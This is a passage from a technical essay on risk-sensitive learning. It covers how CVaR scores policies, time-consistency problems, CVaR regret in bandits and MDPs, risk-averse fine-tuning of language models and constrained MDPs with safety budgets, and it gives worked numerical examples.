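| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each loss | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
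| Chance of a loss per decision | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.00000001 |
| CVaR of a single decision | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expected whole-run loss | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CVaR of whole-run loss | about 120 | about 1,100 | about 2,000 |

Policy A's worst 5% of runs average about 120, roughly two standard deviations above its mean of 100. Because policy B loses something in 9.5% of runs, every run in its worst 5% contains at least one loss of 1,000. A few contain two or more, which raises the average to about 1,100.

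Because CVaR is subadditive, whole-run CVaR can be at most the sum of the CVaRs of the single decisions, which is 10,000 × 0.2 = 2,000 for all three policies. Policy A stays far below that limit because its losses even out over the run. Policy C reaches it because its chance of a loss over the whole run is only one in 10,000, which is below α, so the identity for rare losses applies again and the score is 100/0.05 = 2,000. Although C's losses are a thousand times larger than B's, its score is less than twice as high. A policy with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 100 million would also score 2,000. Even over a whole run, CVaR only multiplies the mean by a constant unless α is lower than the chance of the catastrophe.

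The period over which losses are totalled can also be too long. If an insurer scored the total over 1,000 independent runs, the CVaR would be about 101,000 under policy A and about 121,000 under policy B, a difference of only 20%. That score would mislead anyone who could not survive a single loss of 1,000. A claim that a system "minimises CVaR" is therefore hard to assess unless it specifies which loss is measured and over what period.

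### Plans that a later evaluation overturns

*Static* CVaR scores the total loss over a run once, from the start. If a system re-evaluates its risk partway through, its original plan may no longer score best, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give an example with α = 10%. It is easier to follow with their rewards rewritten as losses, which leaves every comparison the same. At the first stage there is a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of moving to a second stage. There the system has two options:

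- a safe option that always loses 2
- a gamble that loses 1 with probability 90% and 4 with probability 10%.

| | Gamble | Safe option |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at the start | 1.3 | 2 |
| CVaR on reaching the second stage | 4 | 2 |

Viewed from the start, the worst 10% of outcomes are exactly those that reach the second stage. Gambling there gives an average loss of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, which is lower than the loss from the safe option, so the best plan is to gamble. Once the system reaches the second stage, the worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes contains only the loss of 4, so the system switches to the safe option.

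Time consistency rules out such reversals. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) formally defines it as the requirement that if two plans incur the same loss now and the first is no riskier from the next stage on, then the first must be no riskier now.

One remedy is to commit to the original plan, which amounts to changing α along the way. In the example, α must rise from 10% to 100% at the second stage. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) cites a proof that a suitable sequence of levels exists under technical conditions, but notes that the sequence is not easy to derive. Planners can avoid deriving it by using the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. For a fixed b, the formula contains only an ordinary expected value, so standard planning methods work as long as the system tracks its losses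 so far.

An agent committed to minimising static CVaR may take its largest risks when things are already going badly. Gagne and Dayan simulated an agent crossing a grid above a lava pit, with a reward of 3 for reaching the goal, a loss of 2 for giving up and a loss of 15 for falling in. At α = 18%, the committed agent kept heading for the goal even when chance had pushed it to the row beside the pit. If it had started in that row with the same α, it would have given up. The committed agent continued because positions beside the pit were already part of its worst 18% of outcomes, and CVaR averages the outcomes within that tail.

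The other remedy is *dynamic* or nested CVaR, which works backwards from the last stage. It takes the CVaR of the final loss, adds it to the loss of the stage before, takes the CVaR of that sum, and repeats this back to the first stage. In an example from *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), the worst half of runs in a two-step process cost either 2 or 4. Static CVaR at 50% is 3, while dynamic CVaR is 4 because it counts only the bad half of transitions at each step. In the two-stage choice above, dynamic CVaR picks the safe option from the beginning and keeps to it. Its plans are consistent, but it gives up a policy with an overall CVaR of 1.3 for one with a CVaR of 2.

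This pessimism compounds as stages are added. Gagne and Dayan extended their example with a chain of events, each with a 10% probability, that leads to a loss of 7. The probability of that loss is one in 10,000 at the start, but at α = 10% dynamic CVaR treats every link as certain, so the agent accepts a sure loss of 6 to avoid it. Their companion paper, *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021), shows that dynamic CVaR effectively divides a constant hazard by α at each step. When α = 10%, a 5% chance of death per step counts as 50%, which puts the chance of surviving three steps at 12.5% instead of 86%.

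Dynamic CVaR also reintroduces the weakness of scoring single decisions. When decisions are independent, the score of the later stages is a constant, so by the translation property each calculation adds it to the CVaR of the current decision. The total is then the sum of the CVaRs of the single decisions. Policies A, B and C all score 2,000, even though A would almost never come near that level.

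Better design cannot remove the conflict. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that, under fairly general assumptions, only entropic measures both depend solely on the distribution of losses and allow consistent planning stage by stage. If the measure must also be coherent, only the mean and the worst case remain. Static CVaR with commitment seems the better choice for limiting the harm of a deployment, since its score still describes the runs that people care about. It requires that nobody re-optimises the system partway through using the original α.

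### Is extra weight on the tail rational?

Expected-utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern axiomatized in the 1940s, offers a simpler approach. If a loss of 1,000 is a catastrophe, it is more than 1,000 times as bad as a loss of 1, and the loss function should give it a larger value. Suppose the designer enters it as 10,000. Policy B's expected total then rises to 1,000, against 100 for policy A, so A is already better by the ordinary mean. Applying whole-run CVaR as well would raise B's score to about 11,000, which on this view counts the same severity twice.

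CVaR also violates the theory's independence axiom. Under this axiom, someone who prefers X to Y must also prefer a lottery with some chance of X to an otherwise identical lottery with Y in place of X. In the two-stage example, the safe option has a CVaR of 2 and the gamble has a CVaR of 4, so the safe option ranks higher because its CVaR is lower. When each is combined with the same 90% chance of losing nothing, the ranking reverses, because the gamble's CVaR falls to 1.3 while the safe option's stays at 2. A person who followed both rankings might pay to lock in the gamble and then pay again to get out of it.

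The philosopher Lara Buchak denies that rationality requires the axiom. In her theory of risk-weighted expected utility (*Risk and Rationality*, 2013), people differ both in how much they value each outcome and in how willing they are to accept a worse worst case for better prospects elsewhere. Utility represents the first attitude. A separate function r represents the second by weighting each possible improvement over the worst outcome by r(p) instead of its probability p. With r(p) = p², a policy's score equals its expected loss in the worse of two independent runs, which is about 106 for policy A and 191 for policy B. A person can hold that ten losses are exactly ten times as bad as one and still prefer A, so the extra weight need not be double counting.

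Such theories have their own axioms. Gagne and Dayan note that CVaR fits Menahem Yaari's 1987 dual theory of choice, which replaces the independence axiom of expected utility with an alternative form and keeps the other axioms. But CVaR is an extreme case within this family. At α = 5%, r is zero for every improvement with a probability of 95% or less, so two policies with the same worst 5% of outcomes are tied even if one does far better in all the rest. Someone who finds Buchak's argument convincing still has reason to prefer a smoother weighting, or a combination of CVaR and the mean.

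Another defence of CVaR is that the probabilities may be wrong. Föllmer and Weber show that CVaR equals the highest expected loss over all probability models that make no event more than 1/α times as likely as the original model does. At α = 5%, it is the expected loss if an adversary could multiply the chance of any outcome by up to 20. On this view, the extra weight on the worst outcomes is a margin for error in the model, not a response to their severity. That margin is probably too small where the estimated probability of a rare event could be off by a factor of 1,000.

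The practical reply is that nobody knows the right loss scale either. Suppose policy B's catastrophe is as bad as 1,000 small losses, but the designer enters a lower figure. Minimizing the mean favors B for any figure below 1,000, whereas minimizing whole-run CVaR at 5% favors A until the figure drops below about 110. CVaR therefore tolerates an underestimate of up to ninefold. A defender of expected utility can answer that the designer should multiply the loss by nine and keep the mean. That adjustment is easier for others to inspect and dispute, but it covers only the catastrophes the designer has thought to list, while CVaR adds its margin to whatever falls in the tail of the model. If losses are scored one decision at a time, the mean and CVaR at 5% rank A and B the same way, so the choice of criterion doesn't matter there.

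## Learning to minimise conditional value-at-risk

A learner that does not initially know the loss distributions has to estimate their tails from experience, but it rarely sees the outcomes it most needs to know about. Researchers who work on CVaR learning study how long this takes and how much harm the learner may do in the meantime.

### CVaR regret

The usual definition takes ordinary bandit regret and replaces each arm's mean with its CVaR. The best arm is the one with the lowest CVaR, and

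CVaR regret = Σ CVaR_α(arm played in round t) − T × CVaR_α(best arm),

where the sum runs over rounds 1 to T.

Like ordinary bandit regret, CVaR regret depends on the arm the learner chose, not on the resulting loss. Suppose policies A and B are the two arms and α = 0.1%, so that A has a CVaR of 1 and B has a CVaR of 10. B loses nothing 99,999 times in 100,000 and loses 1,000 otherwise, but each play of B adds 9 to the regret in either case.

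A learner with low CVaR regret can still play dangerous arms. *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* (Baudry, Gautron and colleagues, 2020) extends the Lai–Robbins minimum to CVaR. A learner that does well on every problem in a class must still play each inferior arm at least about ln T / d times, where d is now the average evidence from one play that the arm's CVaR is worse than the best arm's.

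Suppose one treatment kills 1% of patients and another kills 4%. At α = 5% their CVaRs are 0.2 and 0.8, and d is about 0.026. Over 10,000 patients, the learner has to give the worse treatment to about 355 people, of whom about 14 die. The better treatment would have killed three or four of them. A learner that never tried the second treatment would do better here, but would fail badly if that treatment were the safer one.

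Algorithms with bounds on CVaR regret suit outcomes that are bad but survivable. Many of them begin by playing every arm once, so the bound gives no protection against a catastrophe that a single play can cause.

### The losses a learner actually incurs

A second definition averages the worst αT losses that the learner incurred during the run and compares the result with what the best policy would have achieved. Rivera Cardoso and Xu (2018), in *Risk-Averse Stochastic Convex Bandit*, call this quantity "CVaR-regret" and the first one "pseudo-CVaR-regret".

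Under the second definition, even a policy that knows every distribution may need to switch arms. Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi (2018), in *A General Approach to Multi-Armed Bandits Under Risk Criteria*, give an example with two rounds and α below 50%, so only the worse outcome counts. The best policy starts with the arm that has the best mean, then chooses its second arm based on the first result. If the first loss is the largest possible, the second choice doesn't affect the score.

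This complication matters less in long runs. Cassel and colleagues show that playing one arm throughout is asymptotically optimal for CVaR if every arm's CVaR is finite. For light-tailed losses, the CVaR of their learner's losses over T rounds is within order √(log T / T) of the best achievable. With an extra condition on the shape of the distributions, the difference shrinks to order (log T)/T.

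Scoring a run's record by its CVaR still does not separate policies A and B. Over 10,000 decisions at α = 5%, the score is the average of the 500 worst losses. Policy A has about 100 losses of 1, so it scores about 0.2. Policy B usually scores 0, but each loss of 1,000 adds 2 to its score. With 0.1 such losses expected per run, its expected score is also 0.2. This score averages over the worst decisions within a run, unlike whole-run CVaR, which averages over the worst runs.

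Rivera Cardoso and Xu study choices from a continuous range, such as the dose of a drug. One observed loss says little about the CVaR of a dose, but it is enough to calculate

z + (loss − z)₊/α

for any threshold z. This is the quantity that the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula averages, so the learner can adjust the dose and the threshold together by gradient descent.

This method's bound on average pseudo-CVaR-regret falls only as 1/(αT^(1/4)). Under a stronger convexity condition, its bound on the CVaR-regret of the actual losses falls as 1/(α^(3/2)T^(1/8)). With losses between 0 and 1, α = 5% and all other constants set to 1, the second bound drops below 1 only after about 4 × 10¹⁵ rounds. A more complicated algorithm brings the first rate close to the optimal 1/√T, but its bound scales poorly with the number of dimensions.

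### An optimistic algorithm, step by step

Most CVaR bandit algorithms follow the same principle as UCB, judging each arm by the best performance that is plausible given its past losses. Tamkin and colleagues' CVaR-UCB (2019) draws a band around the distribution of each arm's past losses, wide enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. It then plays the arm whose most favourable distribution within the band has the lowest CVaR.

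Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, refine the idea in an algorithm called Bernstein-UCB. For K arms with losses between 0 and 1, each round goes as follows:

1. For each arm and each threshold b, the learner calculates the average amount by which the arm's past losses exceed b.
2. It subtracts a bonus of √(2αℓ/n) + ℓ/n, where n is the number of times it has played the arm, ℓ is ln(KT/δ), and δ is the chance of failure that the designer accepts.
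3. It divides the result by α, adds b, and finds the b that gives the lowest total. This is an optimistic estimate of the arm's CVaR.
4. It plays the arm with the lowest estimate and records the loss.

The bonus shows why risk aversion requires so much data. After the division by α, the margin of error for CVaR is

√(2ℓ/(αn)) + ℓ/(αn).

The number of plays appears only in the product αn, so n plays give the same margin that αn plays would give for a mean. Only about a fraction α of the plays land in the tail and provide information about how large the bad losses are, while losses below the threshold only help estimate how rarely the arm does badly.

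With two arms, 10,000 rounds and δ = 1%, the margin after 1,000 plays is about 0.18 for the mean. For conditional value-at-risk at α = 5%, it is about 1.05, which is wider than the whole range of possible losses.

The √α in the bonus comes from the variance. At the right threshold, the excess is positive at most a fraction α of the time and never exceeds 1, so its variance is at most α and its standard deviation is at most √α. Dividing by α gives a factor of 1/√α. Using only the range of the losses would give 1/α, which is ten times larger at α = 1%.

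The resulting bound on CVaR regret is of order √(KT/α), up to logarithmic factors, and Wang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Their proof uses pairs of arms that look alike but have very different tails. At α = 1%, an arm that loses 1 with probability 1% has a CVaR of 1, and one that loses 1 with probability 0.8% has a CVaR of 0.8. It takes more than 4,000 plays to gather evidence that favours an arm's true probability over the other by a factor of even 2.7.

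The explicit upper bound has large constants. With two arms, α = 5% and δ = 1%, it exceeds the largest possible regret until the learner has made more than half a million decisions.

Baudry and colleagues base their algorithm on Thompson sampling instead. It gives random weights to each arm's past rewards, calculates the CVaR of the reweighted data, and plays the arm with the best result. For bounded rewards, it reaches the minimum expected CVaR regret as T grows. It also beat two optimistic algorithms in a simulation of choosing planting dates for maize. The guarantee is again about expected regret, so it doesn't control how much CVaR regret varies between runs.

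### Carrying a loss budget

In an MDP, the learner can apply CVaR to the total loss of an episode, which is called static CVaR. The best action then depends on more than the current state. The threshold b in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula acts as a budget, since only losses beyond b count against the plan. Wang and colleagues build on a 2011 result by Bäuerle and Ott, who showed that a policy needs only the current state and the remaining budget. Together, these form an *augmented state*.

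Suppose that at the last step an agent can accept a sure loss of 2 or take a gamble that loses 5 with probability 20% and nothing otherwise. If 2 units of budget remain, the sure loss causes no excess, while the gamble causes an expected excess of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so the agent accepts the sure loss. If no budget remains, the sure loss adds 2 to the excess and the gamble adds 1 on average, so the agent gambles, even though the physical situation is the same.

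Wang and colleagues' algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, uses past episodes to estimate where each action leads. It works backwards from the last step to find the best action for each state and remaining budget, adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. It then chooses the starting budget that gives the lowest optimistic estimate of CVaR, runs an episode, and deducts each loss from the budget as it occurs.

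The theorems are in terms of rewards, with each episode's total between 0 and 1, so the budget becomes a target total and the excess becomes a shortfall below it. CVaR regret is now the sum, over N episodes, of the gap between the best policy's CVaR and that of the policy the learner used. For S states and A actions, Wang and colleagues prove a worst-case lower bound of order √(SAN/α). (They write τ for α.)

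Their upper bound had the same order only if the episode totals of every policy had a probability density above some fixed minimum. Otherwise it was larger by a factor of 1/√α. The condition excludes distributions that give positive probability to a single value, such as the loss from a catastrophe of fixed size.

Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, removed this condition without changing the algorithm. The key step is short:

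1. A target of 0 always scores 0, because no total reward can fall short of it.
2. The learner picks the target b with the highest score, so b − V/α is at least 0, where V is its optimistic estimate of the expected shortfall. V is therefore at most αb, and so at most α.
3. The shortfall lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most its mean, which is at most α plus the error in the estimate.

This is the variance bound that gives the better rate, and it holds for any distribution of totals.

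### How many episodes it takes

For episodes of H steps, Chen's full bound is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

√(SAN/α) + (SAH·N^(1/4) + S²AH)/α.

The first term is the leading term because it grows fastest with N, but it exceeds the N^(1/4) term only when N is greater than about S²A²H⁴/α². For a small problem with S = A = H = 10 and α = 1%, this threshold is 10⁸/10⁻⁴ = 10¹² episodes.

| Episodes | Leading term | Other terms | Bound per episode |
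|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 100,000 | 4.2 million | 4.3 |
| 10⁹ | 3.2 million | 19 million | 0.02 |
| 10¹² | 100 million | 101 million | 0.0002 |

Regret can't exceed 1 per episode, so the bound is uninformative at a million episodes. It becomes informative well before its leading term dominates, but Chen's explicit constants and logarithms delay both points. With them included, the leading term dominates only after more than 10²³ episodes. Those constants are probably larger than necessary, because the proof was designed for simplicity rather than precision.

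A computer has to round the budget to a grid, which introduces error. In the same problem with 10¹² episodes, keeping that error no larger than the leading term takes about ten million budget levels.

Low CVaR regret, which Wang and colleagues describe as a guarantee of safe exploration, guarantees it only on average over many episodes. The bonus steers the learner towards actions it has little data on, and the bound allows the learner to use a policy with a very bad tail in any single episode. Like the bounds on regret tails in MDPs, this bound doesn't account for damage that lasts beyond an episode.

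When catastrophes are rare, we should score whole runs, as policies A, B and C showed, but this also gives the fewest samples. If an episode is a complete deployment, the learner gets one outcome per deployment, and only about a fraction α of those outcomes provide information about the size of losses in the tail. A simulator could supply billions of episodes, but the learned policy would be only as good as the simulator's model of rare events.

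### Changing and adversarial losses

All of these results assume that the loss distributions stay fixed. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025), in *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels*, let the losses and α change over time and compare the learner with the best choice at each step. With enough samples per step, CVaR regret is at most of order T^(2/3) × V^(1/3), where V is the total drift in the losses and α. If the drift continues at a constant rate, V grows in proportion to T and so does the bound, which then no longer guarantees that average regret shrinks to zero.

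The problem is even harder when an adversary chooses the rewards. *Risk-Sensitive Online Learning* (Even-Dar, Kearns and Wortman, 2006) studied learning with expert advice, in which a learner divides its weight among several experts each round and then sees all their rewards. Standard algorithms match the best expert's average reward in the long run, whatever the rewards are. The paper proved that no algorithm can guarantee this for the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean reward divided by its standard deviation, or for the mean minus the standard deviation.

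The counterexample for the second measure has two experts. Expert 1 earns 0 or 2 with equal probability for n rounds, then always earns 1 for the next n rounds. Expert 2 earns 0.25 throughout.

| | Mean minus standard deviation after n rounds | After 2n rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Expert 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert 2, then expert 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A learner that follows expert 2 and then switches raises its mean reward from 0.25 to 0.625, but the jump in rewards also produces a standard deviation of 0.375, which exactly cancels the gain. If it follows expert 1 from the beginning, it is 0.25 behind after n rounds. Even-Dar and colleagues call this effect a "switching cost". In ordinary online learning, a learner that switches to a better expert matches that expert's rewards from then on, but a measure of volatility also penalises the difference between those rewards and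 the learner's earlier ones.

Similar difficulties arise without an adversary. Vakili, Boukouvalas and Zhao (2019), in *Decision Variance in Risk-Averse Online Learning*, prove that worst-case mean-variance regret grows in proportion to T even when the distributions are fixed. The corresponding CVaR regret for bandits grows only as √T.

Even-Dar and colleagues' theorems do not cover CVaR, but a small example rules out a no-regret guarantee for the CVaR of the losses incurred. Let α = 50%. In the first half of a run, a steady expert always loses 0.6 and a risky expert loses 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the second half, either both experts lose 0 in every round or both lose 0.6 in every round, and the learner does not know in advance which.

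- If the later losses are 0, the worst half of the run is the first half. The risky expert's CVaR is 0.5 and the steady expert's is 0.6.
- If the later losses are 0.6, the risky expert's worst half combines losses of 1 with losses of 0.6, for a CVaR of 0.8. The steady expert's is still 0.6.

A learner that gives the risky expert a weight of w in the first half finishes 0.1(1 − w) behind the better expert in the first case and 0.2w behind in the second. For every w, at least one of these gaps is about 0.067 or more, and a longer run does not shrink it. Whether an early loss belongs to the tail depends on later losses, and by then the learner cannot change its early choices.

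Three weaker goals are still achievable. Even-Dar and colleagues show that an existing algorithm, Prod, does nearly as well as any expert if the comparison gives the learner's mean more weight than the expert's and penalises the learner's variance less. For rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, the learner's 1.11 × mean − 0.47 × variance is at least any expert's 0.91 × mean − 0.53 × variance, minus a term that vanishes over time.

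They also recover a no-regret guarantee for *localised* risk, which penalises only deviations from the average of a recent window. The window has to grow more slowly than √T, so a disaster stops adding to the learner's penalty once it is far enough in the past. This suits an investor worried about short-term swings, but not someone worried about lasting harm.

The third option is to aim for a cost within a fixed multiple of the best alternative's, rather than trying to match it. Christianson, Sun and colleagues, in *Risk-Sensitive Online Algorithms*, apply CVaR to the cost of a randomised algorithm and compare it with the lowest cost possible in hindsight. One problem they study is ski rental, where a skier has to decide when to stop renting and buy skis without knowing how long the season will last. The CVaR covers only the algorithm's random choices, because the guarantee already assumes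 the worst possible season.

### Fine-tuning language models

The regret bounds for MDPs apply to problems with a modest number of states, which excludes language models. Developers instead use gradient methods, which have no regret guarantee, and measure the tail afterwards.

Chaudhary and colleagues introduced risk-averse RLHF in *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025). Their method uses an existing reward model and changes only the reinforcement learning step. It ranks sampled responses by reward and updates the language model using the lowest-reward fraction α.

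Liu and colleagues' method lets users choose α after training. A second network predicts the threshold for each prompt and each α. Training adjusts the language model and the threshold together using the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, much as Rivera Cardoso and Xu adjust a dose.

Liu and colleagues trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, tested at the values in between, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. The next table shows results for a model with 70 million parameters on two tasks. In the first, the model must avoid harmful answers in 19 categories, and a separate cost model scores its answers, with higher scores being safer. In the second, it must continue text without toxicity, and the score is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the continuation is toxic.

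| | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Toxicity, worst 20% | Toxicity, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Original model with a risk level in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Risk-averse RLHF at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Risk-averse RLHF at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Risk-averse RLHF at the tested α | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
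| Adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The models trained at α = 0.9 and α = 0.1 are the most informative pair. The main comparison has no model trained on the plain average, so α = 0.9 is the nearest substitute for ordinary RLHF. Over the worst 80% of responses the two models are about equally toxic, but in the worst 20% the α = 0.9 model is nearly three times as toxic. Training for something close to the average left a bad tail that an average score would barely have revealed.

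On these two tasks, the tail-focused model did not lose broader performance. On a third task, writing positive film reviews, it scored 0.79 over the worst 80% of responses, compared with 0.89 for the model trained at α = 0.9. However, the film-review figures are doubtful. The α = 0.9 model scored 0.69 over its worst 60% of responses and 0.89 over its worst 80%. If both figures describe the same responses, those between the worst 60% and the worst 80% would have to average 1.49, but the maximum score is 1. The standard deviations for this task are also around 0.25, larger than most of the differences between the trained models.

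The model that guided training can reward superficial improvements, so Liu and colleagues also used a separate language model, Gemma 4, to judge safety. At α = 0.2 on the harmful-answers task, Gemma 4 judged the adjustable model safer than the prompted one in nearly 99% of comparisons, but judged the separately trained model safer than the adjustable one in 56%. The gains therefore do not seem to come only from exploiting the original scorer, although both judges are AI models and people did not rate the results.

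The smallest α in training was 0.1, so a harmful response with a probability of one in 10,000 got at most ten times its usual weight. To target such a response directly, a developer would need α near 0.0001 and would have to sample tens of thousands of responses per prompt to see even a few from the tail.

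## Limits on total harm

CVaR ranks policies but never rules one out. If every option has very harmful worst cases, a learner that minimises CVaR still picks one, and it tries the others while learning. A designer can instead count harm separately from other losses and cap it, so that the system pursues its ordinary goals only within that limit. A safety budget caps the total harm, or the total chance of catastrophe, over a whole run.

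### Constrained Markov decision processes

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It is an MDP in which each action has a reward and a cost, which measures harm. The best policy has the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is no more than the cap.

A designer could subtract harm from reward and maximise the difference, but would then have to decide in advance how much reward justifies a unit of harm. With a cap, the designer decides how much harm is acceptable, and that limit determines the exchange rate between harm and reward.

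A learner that doesn't know the rewards, costs or transitions tries to keep both regret and violation low. Regret compares its reward with that of the best policy that respects the cap. Violation is the amount by which its expected costs exceed the cap, added up over episodes. Both measures are needed because a learner that ignores the cap can earn more than the best policy within it and have negative regret. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists five earlier algorithms for which the bounds on regret and violation both grow as √K over K episodes. The average violation per episode therefore shrinks toward zero as K grows, as average regret does.

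### How a price on harm works

Many algorithms enforce the cap with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price per unit of cost. In its simplest form the method repeats three steps:

1. The learner chooses the policy with the highest reward minus λ times cost.
2. It runs the policy for an episode and estimates the cost.
3. It adds η × (cost − cap) to λ, where η is the step size, and resets λ to zero if the result is negative.

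Suppose a delivery robot has a fast mode with reward 10 and cost 3, and a careful mode with reward 6 and cost 1. The cap is 2 and η is 0.8.

| Episode | Price λ | Fast mode, 10 − 3λ | Careful mode, 6 − λ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | Fast |
| 2 | 0.8 | 7.6 | 5.2 | Fast |
| 3 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 4.4 | Fast |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.6 | Careful |
| 5 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 4.4 | Fast |

From episode 3 on, the robot alternates between the two modes. Its average reward approaches 8 and its average cost approaches 2. These averages are as good as those of the best permitted policy, which tosses a coin before each episode to choose the mode.

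Each unit of excess cost raises the price λ by η, and each unit of unused allowance lowers it by η unless λ is already zero. The total violation is therefore at most the final price minus the starting price, divided by η. After 10,000 episodes the robot's price is 1.6, so its violation is at most 1.6/0.8 = 2. The violation stays bounded if the price does. The price stays bounded if some policy costs strictly less than the cap, because a high enough price makes the learner choose such a policy, and the price then falls.

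### When a safe day pays for a harmful one

The robot's violation is only 2, even though it exceeded the cap in 5,001 of the 10,000 episodes, because the careful episodes cancelled out the others. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that a learner can have zero regret under measures that allow this cancellation while being unsafe in every other episode. They attribute the problem to the method, which oscillates around the best solution without settling, rather than to loose proofs.

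A stricter measure, positive-part violation, adds up the amounts by which episodes exceed the cap, and episodes below the cap do not offset them. The strictest standard is zero violation in every episode. The next table compares four runs of 10,000 days with a cap of 1 unit of expected harm per day.

| Expected harm | Netted violation | Positive-part violation | Days over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
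| 1 every day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 2 on alternate days | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 on one day, 0 on the rest | 0 | 9,999 | 1 |
| 1.01 every day | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

Under netted violation, the first three runs are equally good and the fourth is the worst. That is reasonable for electricity or money, where only the total matters, but wrong for most serious harms. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* that avoiding a collision today does not repair yesterday's crash.

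Positive-part violation is still a sum, so a bound on it can allow a disaster, just as a bound on regret can. A limit of 100 over 10,000 days permits the fourth run, but also a single day with 101 units of harm. Harm in one step can also be offset by other steps in the same episode if the cap applies only to the episode's total. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) prevents this offsetting by applying a limit at each step, although its algorithm may still exceed the limits while it learns.

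Several recent algorithms reduce or remove the cancellation between episodes. Müller and colleagues slightly shrink the penalty for violations in each round and reward the policy for staying partly random, which damps the oscillation. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) raises the penalty after estimated violations but gives no credit for safe episodes. In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026), positive-part violation hardly grows with the number of episodes T, but the regret bound grows as T^(5/6). At 10,000 episodes, T^(5/6) is about 2,150, while √T is 100.

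The initial penalty for harm also matters, because an algorithm that starts with a penalty of zero, like the robot, has to exceed the cap before it learns to stay within it. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) compares two such algorithms with a third that balances reward and harm from the first episode. The first two had lower regret early on, while they exceeded the cap, but finished with regrets of 94 and 88, compared with 57 for the third. Regret here also excludes cancellation, so the reward they gained by exceeding the cap did not count in their favour.

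### Staying under the cap while learning

Liu, Zhou and colleagues showed that a learner can have zero violation from the first episode and still keep its regret to order √K. Their method is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost:

1. From past episodes, the learner estimates the rewards, costs and transitions, with a margin of error for each.
2. It adds a margin to the estimated rewards, which encourages it to try unfamiliar actions, and another to the estimated costs.
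3. While its data are so poor that even a policy it knows to be safe looks too costly, it uses that policy.
4. After that, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the cap.

With probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ, every policy the learner uses has an expected cost within the cap. The result depends on four assumptions:

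- The learner starts with a policy that is strictly safe, meaning that its expected cost is below the cap. The difference is the policy's slack. The main theorem also assumes that the learner knows the slack, though Liu, Zhou and colleagues show how to relax this.
- The expected cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, and the noise in observed costs has light tails.
- The learner observes the cost of every action it takes.
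- Each episode starts afresh, from the same distribution of states, and the environment's behaviour does not change between episodes.

The last assumption rules out a catastrophe that carries over into later episodes. Stradi and colleagues let an adversary choose the ordinary losses but still require the costs to come from a fixed distribution.

Their algorithm makes the role of slack easy to see. Before each episode, it randomly chooses between the known safe policy and a promising candidate. The probability of choosing the candidate is

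(cap − safe policy's cost) / (candidate's pessimistic cost − safe policy's cost).

If the cap on average harm is 2, the safe policy causes a harm of 1 and the candidate policy might cause a harm of 5, then the candidate runs with probability 1/4. The average harm is at most 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. If the safe policy causes a harm of 1.9 instead, the probability falls to about 3%, so learning is much slower.

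This example also shows that "zero violation" can be a weak guarantee. In a quarter of such episodes, the system runs a policy with an expected cost of up to 5, more than twice the cap, but this is not a violation under the theorem, which averages over the random choice. Similarly, a robot that tosses a coin to choose between its fast and careful modes has zero violation even by the strictest standard, although its actual cost is 3 about half the time.

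The formula also shows why harm has to be bounded. If the candidate might cause 1,000,000 units of harm, the learner can try it in only about one episode in a million, and if the harm has no upper limit, the learner can never try it. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) identifies bounded violations and known slack as the two assumptions that let algorithms of this kind explore aggressively with some known probability.

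Small slack is expensive. Stradi and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose positive-part violation grows more slowly than √T must have regret of order √T/s* on some problems, where s* is the largest slack that any policy has. The policy the learner starts with may have a much smaller slack, s, and earlier bounds depended on that. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, have the learner first search for a safer policy while staying within the cap, then use it as the new fallback. Leaving out other factors, their regret is of order

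√T/s* + 1/(s × s*),

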